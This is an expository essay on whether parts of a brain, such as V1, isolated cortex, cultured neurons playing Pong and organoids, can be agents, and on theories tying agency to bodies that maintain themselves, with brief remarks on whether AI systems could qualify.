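Bennett and Hacker also deny that people think with their brains. Glock disagrees, because the brain is directly responsible for an animal's ability to think. Legs are the organs of running even though they do not run by themselves, and V1, the primary visual cortex, can be an organ of sight in the same way.

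Even if Bennett and Hacker are right, their argument covers only psychological words, and several definitions of agency do not use such words. A bacterium does not decide anything in Bennett and Hacker's sense, but it meets the three conditions that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set for agency. V1 might still be an agent in this simpler sense.

### Contact with the world

V1's reliance on other regions to connect it to the eyes and muscles is a poor reason to deny that it is an agent. The light-sensitive cells of the retina respond directly to light, and motor neurons in the spinal cord make muscles contract, but neither seems more like an agent than V1 does. A drone pilot may see only a screen and touch only a lever, but she chooses where the drone goes.

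V1's output can also affect its later input. When activity in V1 contributes to an eye movement, the image on the retina changes, and so do the signals V1 receives next. One could instead treat the rest of the brain as V1's environment, in which case V1 is always in direct contact with its environment.

A brain region is not passive either, because signals from outside alter activity that is already under way. In *Naturalising Agent Causation*, Potter and Mitchell (2022) cite brain-imaging research in which task-related activity was typically only 1–2% of the background activity in the relevant areas.

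The pilot does have more control over what she sees. She can turn the camera towards an unclear shape because she wants to know what it is. V1 helps to steer the eyes, but so do other regions, and the eyes turn towards whatever the animal needs to see. The difference between V1 and the pilot therefore seems to depend on whose purposes their activity serves.

### Whose standard a region has to meet

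Suppose a patient has a seizure that starts in the visual cortex. The neurons fire much more strongly than usual, and the patient sees coloured shapes that are not there. The neurons are responding as neurons do to that much excitation. We call the seizure a malfunction because the patient can no longer see properly.

Potter and Mitchell explain where this standard comes from. Each neuron responds to some patterns of input and ignores others, and evolution and learning have shaped these responses to suit the goals of the whole organism, above all its survival. A food chemical is good for a bacterium because the bacterium's ancestors survived by swimming towards it. The edge detectors in V1 have a similar history, but they evolved because seeing edges helped the whole animal survive.

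The standard can also change with the animal's needs. In many people blind from birth, V1 responds to touch and sound. If this activity helps a person read Braille, V1 is working well, although the same responses might be a nuisance in a sighted person.

However, things with a role in someone else's life can still be agents. A guide dog does its job well only if its owner crosses the road safely, but the dog can be hungry or frightened however well the owner is doing. V1 differs from the dog if it has only a role and no needs of its own.

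The living cells in V1 complicate the argument, because a cell can thrive at the body's expense, as a cancer cell does when it keeps dividing. It is much harder to find anything that V1 as a whole succeeds at when it fails the animal. During the seizure, for example, the region stops contributing to sight and gains nothing in return.

V1 helps regulate its own conditions, since its active neurons cause nearby blood vessels to widen. But it cannot make blood, and it does not build a boundary around itself as a bacterium does. Anatomists define its borders by the arrangement of its cells and its map of the visual field.

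### How a mouse decides

If a single region made all of an animal's decisions, it might look like an agent inside the animal. The most extensive evidence on this comes from the International Brain Laboratory, a group of laboratories in Europe and the United States that ran the same experiment with the same equipment. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) presents its recordings from 139 mice.

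In each trial, a striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse had 60 seconds to move it to the centre by turning a wheel with its front paws. A correct turn earned a drop of water, while a wrong one brought a burst of noise and a short wait. The experimenters varied the contrast of the patch from 100% down to 0% (invisible). After the first 90 trials, they also made the patch appear on one side with 80% probability, and switched the more likely side every 20 to 100 trials without any signal. When the patch was invisible, a mouse could beat chance only by working out from earlier trials which side was more likely. The mice were right on 81.4% of all trials and on 58.7% of those with an invisible patch.

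The researchers inserted 699 probes through 279 brain areas and recorded 621,733 units of neural activity. Of these, 75,708 passed strict checks as individual neurons, and the main analyses used 62,857 of them from 201 regions. To find signals of the coming choice, the researchers compared neural activity in the last tenth of a second before left and right turns of the wheel, holding constant which side the patch was on and which side was more likely.

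About 4% of the neurons fired differently depending on which way the mouse was about to turn. These neurons were in the cortex, thalamus, midbrain, hindbrain, cerebellum and elsewhere, though the signals were relatively weak in many parts of the cortex. Only 0.5% of neurons responded to the side of the patch in the first tenth of a second after it appeared. Those responses spread in a clearer order, reaching the visual thalamus after about 34 milliseconds, V1 after about 42, and parts of the midbrain and hindbrain after 100 to 120.

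V1 was also involved before the patch appeared. Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, used recordings from the same project to look for the mouse's expectation about which side was more likely. They could estimate this expectation from activity during the pause before the patch in 73 of 242 regions (30%), including V1. A stricter analysis, which added images of cortical activity, left 58 regions. Information about the expectation also flowed back to V1 from higher areas, so the brain does not simply add it after V1 has processed the image.

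Other experiments have found similarly widespread signals. In *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, Khilkevich, Lohse and colleagues (2024) trained mice to report changes in an ambiguous image. After the mice had learned the task, small groups of neurons in most brain areas accumulated evidence about the image. In the preprint *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) recorded from more than 20 regions while mice made complex sequences of licks, and traced where and when signals of motor decisions emerged.

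Brain regions can do different work even when signals are widespread. In *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice* (Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2024), mice judged the pitch of tones while the rewards for the two answers varied. Activity in the auditory cortex indicated the tone regardless of the reward the mouse expected, while activity in the secondary motor cortex indicated the choice.

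A signal can also predict a choice without helping to make it. Some of the activity may be a copy of a command that another region has already sent. Meshulam and colleagues note that when other researchers silenced regions that seemed to be involved in decisions, behaviour sometimes changed little. They conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a few brain systems produce a given behaviour, but do not show what each system contributes.

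### A decision without a central decider

In *Cortical mechanisms of action selection*, the neuroscientist Paul Cisek (2007) distinguishes two problems that an animal always faces: which of the available actions to choose, and exactly how to perform it. His "affordance competition hypothesis" is that the brain works on both at once by preparing several possible actions that compete with each other. On the traditional view, the brain first builds a picture of the world, then makes a decision, and finally plans and carries out a movement.

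*Embodied decisions as active inference* gives the example of a footballer choosing which teammate to pass to. On Cisek's account, the player's parietal and premotor cortex start preparing both passes, while other regions strengthen one plan or the other. For example, the prefrontal cortex might strengthen the pass that the coach asked for, and the basal ganglia the one that has worked before. According to a summary in *Getting into predictive processing's great guessing game*, the first area to commit to an action influences the rest until they reach a "distributed consensus". Any of several areas might commit first, so none of them permanently controls the decision.

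In *Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions*, participants took longer to start reaching when they had to choose between two targets than when there was only one, but they were better at stopping the movement when told to. This offers some support for competition between plans, because two plans that weaken each other would explain both results. But the traditional view can also explain them, since people who have not yet chosen a target have no movement to cancel.

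Brain regions also may not divide neatly into those for perceiving, deciding and acting. Cisek (2012), in *The Vanishing Central Executive*, points out that even the activity of individual neurons often mixes sensory, cognitive and motor functions.

This evidence counts against a single decision-maker inside the brain, but it does not show that a region is not an agent. Jurors reach a verdict together, and each of them is an agent. Even if one region settled every choice, that alone would not make it an agent, since a coin toss can settle which team kicks off and a coin is not an agent.

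### The case for the whole organism

Potter and Mitchell argue that the organism itself causes its actions, partly on the grounds that its decisions are distributed. They are responding to the worry that the real cause is always some part of the organism, which would leave the agent out of the explanation.

Potter and Mitchell give the example of a bacterium swimming towards food. A well-understood chain of molecules links the receptor that detects the food to the flagellum that drives the cell. But the cell's metabolic state can change its response to the same chemical, so the chain looks like the whole cause of the swimming only in experiments that hold that state constant. Activity in the visual cortex likewise changes when an animal runs or moves its face. Potter and Mitchell conclude that in such a tightly integrated system, the power to act belongs to the whole system.

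This conclusion is too strong if it rests on integration alone. A part of the brain can be a cause even though its effects depend on other parts, just as striking a match causes a flame even though the match needs oxygen to light. Damage to V1 causes blindness while damage to many other regions does not, so researchers can identify what V1 contributes. Integration also extends beyond the body, since a young mouse's behaviour depends on its mother and littermates.

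Potter and Mitchell also respond to the objection that all causation happens at the level of molecules. Suppose a neuron fires whenever three of its five inputs are active. Any of the ten possible sets of three would make it fire, so the number of active inputs explains the firing better than the exact molecular details do. But this reasoning applies to patterns inside V1 as much as to patterns across the whole animal, so it gives no reason to treat the organism as special.

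Integration is one of eight criteria that Potter and Mitchell propose for an agent that causes its own actions. V1 meets several of the others to some extent, since it persists, is active without input, and responds in ways shaped by its history. It does less well on two others. It lacks the physical boundary an agent needs to maintain a different state from its surroundings, and although things should matter to an agent as a whole, the purposes that shaped V1's responses are the animal's. Potter and Mitchell treat all eight criteria as matters of degree, so on their account V1 is a poor candidate for agency but does not fail them completely.

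### Agents made of agents

In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), the biologist Michael Levin argues that parts and wholes can both be agents. He says that all known minds belong to systems made of parts, and that the parts of living things are themselves "agents in important ways". Levin considers the ability to pursue goals the core of being a self. In his view, a self can contain smaller selves, and it changes their options so that they serve its goals by following simple rules.

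Some of Levin's evidence comes from animals that rebuild their bodies. If a trained flatworm loses its head, the tail can grow a new brain, and the new worm appears to retain what the old one learned. The cells of an embryo also build a body together, which Levin treats as pursuing a shared goal of correct anatomy.

Levin proposes estimating how much agency something has by testing which way of changing its behaviour works best. People have to rebuild a clock to change its behaviour, but they can reset a thermostat, train a dog or reason with another person. Levin accepts that these estimates depend partly on the observer's limitations.

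V1 would probably rank above a clock on this scale, since practice can change how its neurons respond. But in an experiment like the International Brain Laboratory's, researchers reward a thirsty mouse with water. V1 itself does not get thirsty, so they can train it only by training the mouse. (Researchers have also tried to train brain tissue outside an animal, where this obstacle does not arise.) Levin's case is therefore stronger for single cells and regenerating tissue than for a region of an adult brain.

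The computer scientist Marvin Minsky also described the mind as a collection of agents, in *The Society of Mind* (1986), but he meant much less by the word. In his example of a child stacking blocks, an agent called Builder calls on simpler agents that find a block, pick it up and put it in place. Together they seem to know how to build a tower, but Builder alone only switches other agents on and off. V1 counts as an agent in Minsky's sense, which requires only that it perform a simple task, so calling it one is compatible with the view that only the animal has purposes.

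### Embedded and still an agent

Being embedded in an animal does not by itself show that V1 is not an independent agent, since people can be embedded in larger systems too. Jasanoff notes that the brain is often pictured as the captain of a ship, in charge of the body. An ordinary sailor is a more useful comparison for a single region.

A sailor who works in the engine room of a cargo ship resembles V1 in several ways, but she is clearly an agent. She cannot see the sea and knows about it only from gauges and orders. She affects the ship's course only through the engine and the people on the bridge. The ship's needs determine whether she is doing her job well, and the captain, the navigator and the owners all help decide where the ship goes. She also depends on the ship for food, water and shelter.

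The difference between the sailor and V1 is better explained by the fact that a voyage can go well for the ship and badly for her than by her freedom to leave. She would still be an agent if the captain refused to let her go ashore. If she is exhausted, she can ask for rest or work more slowly, even if this delays the cargo. She also has a body that keeps itself alive as long as it gets food and air. V1 may stay healthy in a sick animal, but for V1, being healthy means that the animal can see with it.

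The strongest of the four reasons is that V1 has no standard of success apart from its role in the animal. Bennett and Hacker's argument may show that V1 does not literally see or decide, but it does not rule out simpler kinds of agency. The sailor also has indirect contact with the world and shares decisions, so these two features alone cannot rule out agency.

V1 has no separate standard of success, so it is not independent, but it could still be an agent in some sense. It responds to signals and changes with experience, and its cells may be agents in the way that a bacterium is. On the causal test from Kenton and colleagues, V1 is much like the thermostat. It might adapt if its activity began to have different effects, but only with outside help, in this case reward signals from elsewhere in the brain. A part with its own standard of success, whether tissue or an artificial network, could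 be an agent even if it were as deeply embedded as V1.

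## What brain tissue does when cut off from the body

If V1 lacks agency only because it is embedded in an animal, tissue like it should show some agency when separated from the animal. Surgeons and biologists have separated brain tissue in several ways, mostly for other purposes. Some of this tissue enters a state like deep sleep, and some appears to learn. Much of the difference seems to depend on which connections the tissue keeps or gains.

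### An isolated half of the cortex

Some children have severe epilepsy that starts in one damaged half of the brain and does not respond to drugs. Surgeons can treat it with a hemispherotomy, in which they cut the fibres that link the damaged cortex to the thalamus, the basal ganglia, the brainstem and the other half of the brain. They leave the cortex in the skull with its blood supply, so it stays alive, but it receives no signals from the senses (except smell, in some cases) and cannot send any to the muscles.

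Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, examined what this cortex does while the child is awake. They used scalp recordings of electrical activity (EEG) from 10 children at a hospital in Milan. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven children and a large region at the back and side of one hemisphere in the other three. Each child was recorded at rest once in the year before surgery and once between 7 and 35 months after it.

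After surgery, the isolated cortex produced large, slow waves, fewer than two per second, as the cortex does in deep sleep. The power of these waves rose on the isolated side in all 10 children. Colombo and colleagues also measured how quickly power falls as frequency rises. Roughly, P(f) ∝ f^β, where P is power, f is frequency and β is a negative number called the spectral exponent. Activity at 10 cycles per second has a hundredth of the power of activity at 1 cycle per second if β is −2, and a thousandth if β is −3. A more negative exponent therefore means that slow activity dominates, which is typical of deep sleep and general anaesthesia.

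The exponent became more negative on the isolated side in every child but did not change significantly on the other side. Compared with recordings from 44 healthy children, the connected half looked awake, while the isolated half fell between the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep. But the isolated half's waves were smaller and longer than in ordinary sleep, and it lacked spindles, the brief bursts of faster activity that depend on the thalamus.

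The connected half had also lost its links to the other half, but it did not slow down. Colombo and colleagues therefore think the slowing came mainly from the loss of input from below the cortex. Sleep recordings from patients whose hemispheres had been surgically separated only from each other support this. In *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation*, slow waves crossed between the hemispheres less often, but the patients did not start to sleep with one half at a time.

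The surgery leaves the isolated cortex unable to move anything, so we learn little from its failure to act. The slow waves are more informative, because they suggest that the cortex has also stopped doing most of what it does in a waking person. This is still uncertain, because two earlier brain-imaging studies found that networks in the isolated half remained intact, including one that is active in daydreaming. The tissue was diseased before surgery, and 19 electrodes on the scalp could miss a small patch of wakeful activity.

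The operation is also an imperfect test of independence, because it removes the signals that keep the cortex awake along with everything else. The result still counts against the idea that a region of cortex contains an agent that the rest of the animal restrains.

### Animals without a cortex

In the opposite experiment, researchers remove the cortex and leave the rest of the animal connected. A casual observer might not notice anything wrong with rats that lost their cortex soon after birth. They grow up to walk, climb, swim, groom, play and defend themselves. They can mate, and the females can raise pups, though less skilfully than other rats. They are worse at fine paw movements but learn some tasks as readily as intact rats.

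The neuroscientist Björn Merker based an argument on such evidence in *Consciousness Without a Cerebral Cortex* (2007). An animal must decide what to turn towards, what to do and which of its needs is most urgent, and each answer affects the others. For example, a hungry rat might cross open ground that a frightened rat should avoid. Merker argued that structures in the upper brainstem bring these three questions together, because they receive signals about the surroundings and the body and connect to circuits for movement. In his view, the cortex gives the brainstem better information but does not replace it. Merker wrote mainly about consciousness, but the rats are better evidence about action, because observers can see it.

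Merker gives the example of cats that lose the visual cortex on one side and stop responding to objects on the opposite side of space. In 1966 James Sprague found that such cats began to turn towards these objects again after he removed the superior colliculus, which helps to steer the eyes, on the undamaged side. The usual explanation is that the first injury left the colliculus on the damaged side intact but suppressed, and the second lifted the suppression, so whether that colliculus worked depended on activity elsewhere in the brain.

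Merker's evidence shows that a rat can act without a cortex, but not that the brainstem makes the decisions in a rat that has one. The International Brain Laboratory found signals of the upcoming choice in both the cortex and the brainstem of mice. Young brains can also reorganise after an injury, and adult humans rely more heavily on the cortex than rats do. The rats also do not show that a brainstem alone is an agent, because they still have eyes, muscles, a gut and an appetite.

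### One decider or two

Surgeons treat some other cases of epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the hemispheres. Colombo and colleagues note that in these split-brain patients, each hemisphere keeps its connections to the lower brain and can still interact with the body and the world.

In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga began testing what each half of the brain could do. When they flashed a picture to the left of where a patient was looking, the signal reached only the right hemisphere. Speech usually depends on the left hemisphere, so the patient often reported seeing nothing, yet the left hand could pick out the matching object. Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux later showed one patient a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left. His right hand chose a picture of a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked about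 the shovel, he said it was for cleaning out the chicken shed. He seems to have invented this reason, because the speaking half of his brain had not seen the snow.

Split-brain patients mostly behave as one person in daily life, although such results suggest two decision-makers in one head. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that two patients also behaved as one person in the laboratory. The patients could indicate whether and where something had appeared on either side, answering aloud or with either hand, but they could not tell whether two items on opposite sides were the same. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation had divided perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

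Gazzaniga and others replied that each hemisphere has some control over both hands. One hemisphere can also give the other hints through the body, such as by moving the head slightly. A 2020 review, whose authors included researchers from both sides, left the question open.

Even if a split-brain patient has two deciders, they may not be two independent agents. The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter argues that such a patient is one person with two thinkers, each of which can act for its own reasons. The two could disagree about which picture to choose, but they could hardly have separate interests in staying alive, because they would share a stomach and a bloodstream, and a missed meal would be bad for both.

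### Neurons connected to a game

Cultured neurons have no body, so researchers have to supply all their inputs and outputs. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* describes early cultures that controlled a simulated animal, a simulated aircraft and robots. In the best-known later experiment, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues connected neurons to a version of the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022).

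Kagan and colleagues grew roughly a million cells from mouse embryos or human stem cells on a chip covered in electrodes. Eight of the electrodes sent the cells pulses whose position indicated where the ball was relative to the paddle, and whose rate rose from 4 to 40 per second as the ball approached. Every hundredth of a second, software counted the neurons' spikes in two sets of "motor" regions and moved the paddle up or down depending on which set was more active.

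When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes delivered the same rapid pulses for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the cells received pulses at random places and times for four seconds. After a pause, the ball set off again in a random direction. This feedback was based on the free energy principle, a theory that living systems act to make their input more predictable. If the theory is right, neurons should change their activity to avoid the random pulses, even without a reward such as food.

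The main comparison covered 399 sessions of 20 minutes. Rallies became longer after the first five minutes when either mouse or human neurons played with full input. They did not become longer when the chip had no cells, when random noise moved the paddle, or when neurons moved the paddle without receiving signals about the ball. Human neurons started worse than the chips without cells, so some of their improvement was recovery from a poor start. Still, both kinds of neurons beat every control group in the last 15 minutes.

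A second set of 486 sessions varied the feedback. Some cultures received the usual pulses after hits and misses. Others received no pulses after a hit and a silent pause after a miss. For a third group, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and the game continued. All three groups received signals about the ball's position, but only the first improved over time. The silent group did better than the third group later in the session, though by a smaller margin.

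The cultures thus needed more than information about the ball, but the experiment did not isolate what they needed, because the groups differed both in how much stimulation they received and in whether it depended on their play. A stricter control would give one culture a recording of the feedback that another culture's play had produced. Kagan and colleagues call their conclusions about the loop tentative because of this confound, and suggest testing stimulation that is disconnected from the game.

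The predictability explanation is also unsettled. Kagan and colleagues used the entropy of the neurons' responses as an indirect measure of surprise. Entropy rose after the random pulses, as they had predicted, but rose even more after the silent pauses, which produced less learning. They accept that avoiding surprise may be too simple an explanation. They also discuss the possibility that rapid, regular pulses stabilise the connections between neurons while random pulses disrupt them, which would not require the neurons to prefer anything.

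The cultures clearly improved within a session, but Kagan and colleagues found no robust learning from one session to the next over several days, and the cultures seemed to start over each time.

### From flat cultures to organoids

Later experiments have used brain organoids, small three-dimensional clumps of tissue grown from stem cells. In *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids*, researchers turned signals from a touch sensor into electrical pulses and used the organoids' responses to identify Braille letters. Because the responses had no effect on what the organoids received next, the researchers describe the work as a test of encoding and decoding, and say that testing learning would require feedback.

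In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues did provide feedback. The organoids, which were grown from mouse stem cells according to ScienceAlert's *Scientists grew mini brains then trained them to solve an engineering problem*, had to keep a pole upright on a virtual cart by moving the cart left and right. This requires constant small corrections. UC Santa Cruz (2026), where the team works, reports a success rate of 46% with training that adapted to the organoid, against 4.5% with random training. Both groups received training signals, so stimulation alone is a less likely explanation for the difference. This addresses part of the problem in the Pong experiment.

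The tissue still failed more often than it succeeded. In Science News' *Clumps of mouse brain cells can learn to play a virtual game*, the neurobiologist Lena Smirnova, who leads another organoid group, treats the result as evidence of short-term memory. Organoids have not yet shown long-term memory.

### The dispute over "sentience"

Kagan and colleagues described their neurons as intelligent and sentient. Thirty neuroscientists objected in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023) and defended what they called a widespread negative reaction among scientists. When the experiment came out, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre had called the results "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

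Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had meant "sentient" in a modest sense. They had defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, which does not require experience. They agreed that they had left out some earlier work and suggested that papers in the field include glossaries. Their definition is clear, but most readers take "sentient" to mean able to feel, and the experiment has no bearing on that.

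Van Till and Bunnik (2024), in *The End of Personification*, see the dispute as another case of the mereological fallacy, or taking a part for the whole. They warn that headlines about brain cells "playing" a game encourage people to treat a dish of cells as a small person. They also want researchers to stop saying that neurons learn.

The warning about "playing" is sound, because the neurons received pulses and produced spikes, and the paddle and ball existed only in the software. An engineer could have displayed the same exchange as a car staying in its lane. The ban on "learn" goes too far, since biologists commonly use the word for a lasting change in response to experience, even in animals as simple as sea slugs. The mistake also differs slightly from the one Bennett and Hacker described, because an organoid is not part of an animal. People know which abilities similar tissue supports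 in a person and assume that the tissue in the dish has them too.

### What a loop adds

Cases of isolated brain tissue differ in whether signals reach the tissue, whether its activity affects anything outside it, and whether those effects change the signals it receives next.

| Tissue | Signals in | Signals out | Effects return | What researchers observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex after hemispherotomy | None, or only smell | No | No | Slow waves like those of deep sleep |
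| Organoid in the Braille experiment | Yes | Yes | No | Responses that help to identify letters |
| Neurons connected to Pong | Yes | Yes | Yes | Longer rallies within a session |
| Organoid balancing a pole | Yes | Yes | Yes | More success after adaptive training |
| One hemisphere of a split-brain patient | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the body | Choices that the other half may be unable to explain |
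| Brain of a rat without a cortex | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the body | Feeding, play and mating |

Agent-like behaviour appears only in the rows with a complete loop. This fits the idea that what tissue can do depends on how it is connected, and that being part of an animal gives V1 abilities instead of suppressing them. But the rows also differ in many other ways, including the tissue's age, health and type, so the table cannot show that the loop alone makes the difference.

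A loop alone is also not enough to produce learning. Kagan and colleagues put human kidney cells, which are not electrically active, on the same chips and found no learning. A thermostat has a loop with the room it heats, and it does not learn either. Giving a language model tools also creates a loop, so whether this makes the model an agent depends on what it does with the results.

The neurons in the Pong experiment did change with feedback, so they might do better than a thermostat on the causal test from Kenton and colleagues. Experimenters could reverse the feedback, so that a miss brought the regular pulses and a hit brought the random ones. Neurons that learn in the way Kagan and colleagues propose should then start missing the ball, without anyone rebuilding them. This would suggest that hitting the ball had been only a means to predictable input, just as the mouse's position on the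 ice was only a means to the cheese. If the neurons kept returning the ball, that would be evidence against the free energy explanation.

Passing that test would make the culture an agent in one fairly limited sense. In *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*, McKeown (2023) considers a more elaborate system, in which researchers join a brain organoid to a retinal organoid to imitate the inputs, outputs and feedback of a sense organ. That system would still lack a body and most of a person's abilities. The culture also has little at stake in its game, because the neurons on the chip get fresh nutrients every two days whether or not they hit the ball, whereas a rat without a cortex starves if it stops eating.

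## Whether an agent must have a body that it maintains

Some biologists and philosophers think that only a system whose survival depends on what it does, as the rat's does, can be an agent. They often say that agents need bodies, but this can mean at least three things: that an agent must exist as a physical thing, that it must sense and act in a loop, or that it must keep itself in existence. Only the third requirement excludes most AI systems outright.

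### What "having a body" can mean

If an agent only has to exist physically, a neural network qualifies while it is running. A mathematical function does nothing by itself, but a running network consists of electrical activity in chips. In *The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre*, Korecki and Carissimo (2026) argue that people are wrong to call AI disembodied, because its body is often a data centre. This body is unusual because any other data centre could run the same program, whereas an antelope's nervous system works only in an antelope.

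The loop requirement excludes a language model that answers one question and stops, but not a network whose runtime lets it edit a program, run the tests, read the errors and edit again. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that even models that accept images lack a proper loop, because they analyse a still picture and do not explore their surroundings. This is true of a model that receives a single picture, but a system that can enlarge part of the picture or open another file influences what it receives next.

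Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, see no difference in principle between choosing a movement and choosing words, which counts against the view that only physical movement is action. They think a robot's partial control over what it senses only helps it learn more efficiently, since a program without a robot could learn the same causes and effects from a large enough set of data. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, also warn that researchers tend to treat movement through space as the main form of embodiment because they are used to studying animals with nervous systems. Software can also have physical consequences, and a program that deletes a hospital's records may do more harm than a robot that knocks over a shelf of them.

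### The argument from self-maintenance

Several authors argue that an agent must keep itself in existence. Their reasoning differs in detail, but most of it fits the following steps:

1. An agent acts on goals of its own.
2. A goal is a system's own only if success or failure matters to that system, and not just to its makers or users.
3. Success or failure matters to a system only if the system's existence depends on its own activity.
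4. The existence of a deployed neural network does not depend on its own activity in this way.
5. Deployed neural networks are therefore not agents.

Step 1 distinguishes actions from other events. Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of a person who reaches for a bike and a person whom the wind pushes towards it. Only the first has acted, because the second wasn't trying to get to the bike. Step 2 excludes the thermostat, since a cold room is a problem for the householder, not the thermostat. Step 3 is the most disputed, and its defenders rely on two theories of how living things maintain themselves.

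### Systems that produce themselves

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term "autopoiesis" (self-production) in the early 1970s. By their definition, quoted in *Autopoiesis of the artificial* (Bianchini, 2023), an autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, and those components must continually regenerate the network and make it a distinct unit in space.

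A living cell is the standard example. According to *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023), the cell's metabolism makes proteins, fats and nucleic acids, many of which fold and fit together correctly only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition. The cell must also make the membrane and transport proteins that maintain this composition by controlling what enters and leaves.

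The opposite is allopoiesis, which *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica* defines as the production of something other than the system's own organisation. A car factory is allopoietic because it makes cars rather than factories, and so is a language model, because it produces text rather than weights or chips. A running instance comes slightly closer to autopoiesis, because each token it produces becomes part of the text it uses to produce the next, but that text does not build or repair the network.

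Maturana and Varela's definition of autopoiesis does not specify what a system must be made of. Bianchini points out that an artificial system could meet the definition if its parts had the right relations to one another. He finds that most AI systems lack the main features of autopoiesis, but he does not think anything in principle prevents them from having these features.

### Closure of constraints

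The second theory develops Immanuel Kant's idea that an organism is a thing whose parts produce one another and exist for the sake of one another and the whole (quoted in Mossio, Bich and Moreno, 2013). *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (Montévil and Mossio, 2015) makes this idea more exact by separating processes from constraints. A process is a change, such as the flow of blood. A constraint affects a process but stays the same while the process takes place. An artery, for example, directs the blood but hardly changes during one heartbeat.

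Over months or years the artery does wear, and its cells have to rebuild it. They need oxygen to do so, so the artery depends on the heart and lungs, which depend on other organs in the same way.

| Constraint | Process it affects | What its upkeep requires |
|---|---|---|
| Heart | Movement of the blood | Oxygen from the lungs, which vessels carry to the heart muscle |
| Vessels | Route of the blood | Oxygen from the lungs and a heart to move the blood |
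| Lungs | Exchange of gases with the air | Blood that the heart moves through the vessels |

Closure of constraints is this mutual dependence, in which each constraint depends on others and helps maintain at least one of them. The three organs are only part of the set, since they also need a gut and kidneys. Montévil and Mossio stress that a living system always needs energy and matter from outside, so "closure" does not mean that the body is sealed off.

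Many natural cycles lack closure. Rain feeds rivers, rivers feed the sea and the sea feeds the clouds, but these are stages of one process, and none of them stays the same while it directs the others. A candle flame is a harder case, because its heat melts the wax that feeds it. Jaeger thinks organisms go further than flames, because they use energy to build the structures that direct the flow of energy. The philosopher Justin Garson objects that closure applies to many simple systems that nobody would call alive. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, consider closure outside biology highly unlikely, although they allow that an ecosystem or a partnership between species might have it.

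If closure is real, it helps to determine where a system ends, which the measures of autonomy in bits could not do. Montévil and Mossio use it to draw boundaries between living systems. By this criterion, the primary visual cortex (V1) is one constraint inside an animal and does not have closure by itself. It directs visual signals, needs blood, and helps the animal find the food that keeps the blood supplied.

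The theory also offers an account of what a part is for. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) defines a function as an effect that belongs to such a closed set of dependences. Pumping blood is a function of the heart because it helps to maintain the body that maintains the heart. The heart's thumping sound does not help to maintain the body, so making it is not a function. On this account, the standard for judging whether a heart or a visual cortex has failed comes from the animal's present organisation, not only from its evolutionary past.

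### From staying alive to having goals

So far the theory explains how organisms persist, but not whether they want anything. Mossio and Bich argue that because the constraints maintain one another, the organism as a whole helps to determine its own existence. They conclude that its activity has a natural end, which is to keep the organism going. Jaeger likewise calls staying alive an organism's primary goal and adds that nobody told it to pursue it.

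Authors in this tradition call living things precarious, meaning that they fall apart unless they keep working to prevent it. According to Barandiaran and Almendros, precariousness makes some things good for a bacterium and others bad. Sugar is good for it because its metabolism needs sugar, and a chemical that dissolves its membrane is bad. A stone can also fall apart, but it does nothing to hold itself together.

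Maturana and Varela did not accept this step when they set out their theory. In *Dispensability of Teleonomy*, they argued that biologists do not need the notion of purpose to understand how living things are organised (Maturana and Varela, 1980). *Living systems* compares their approach with the "enactive" one that grew out of it, and finds that the two differ over whether to describe organisms in terms of purpose and agency. So a sceptic can accept autopoiesis and still reject step 3. They can say that sugar raises the bacterium's chance of persisting and poison lowers it, without claiming that persisting is the bacterium's goal.

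Some goals also conflict with survival. A honeybee may die when it stings an intruder, and people sometimes give their lives for a cause. Jaeger explains most animal self-sacrifice by its benefit to relatives, and treats human suicide as a rare exception that takes great effort. This explains how such behaviour could evolve, but it does not show that a person who dies for a cause was trying to stay alive.

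Barandiaran and Almendros have a better answer. They think that norms can also come from habits, which form a network that sustains itself as a person acts. Someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher wants to write a good paper, and writing it strengthens the habits that make her a philosopher. If she fails, that threatens who she is, even if her body is safe. If self-sustaining habits can be enough for agency, an artificial system might be an agent without a metabolism. Present networks mostly lack such habits, because ordinary use leaves their weights unchanged. A system that keeps notes on what worked and relies on them later has something a little closer to a habit.

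### Putting a number on what is at stake

Solé and colleagues define agency as the capacity of a system to regulate its interactions with its surroundings so as to maintain itself, and they propose a way to measure it. Let V(x, E) be the distance between a system in state x, in environment E, and a point at which it breaks down for good. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each situation. The viability that the system can expect to accumulate over a period T is

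J(π) = E_π [ ∫₀ᵀ V(x(t), E(t)) dt ],

and its agency is 𝒜 = |∂J/∂π|, which is how strongly that total responds to a change in policy.

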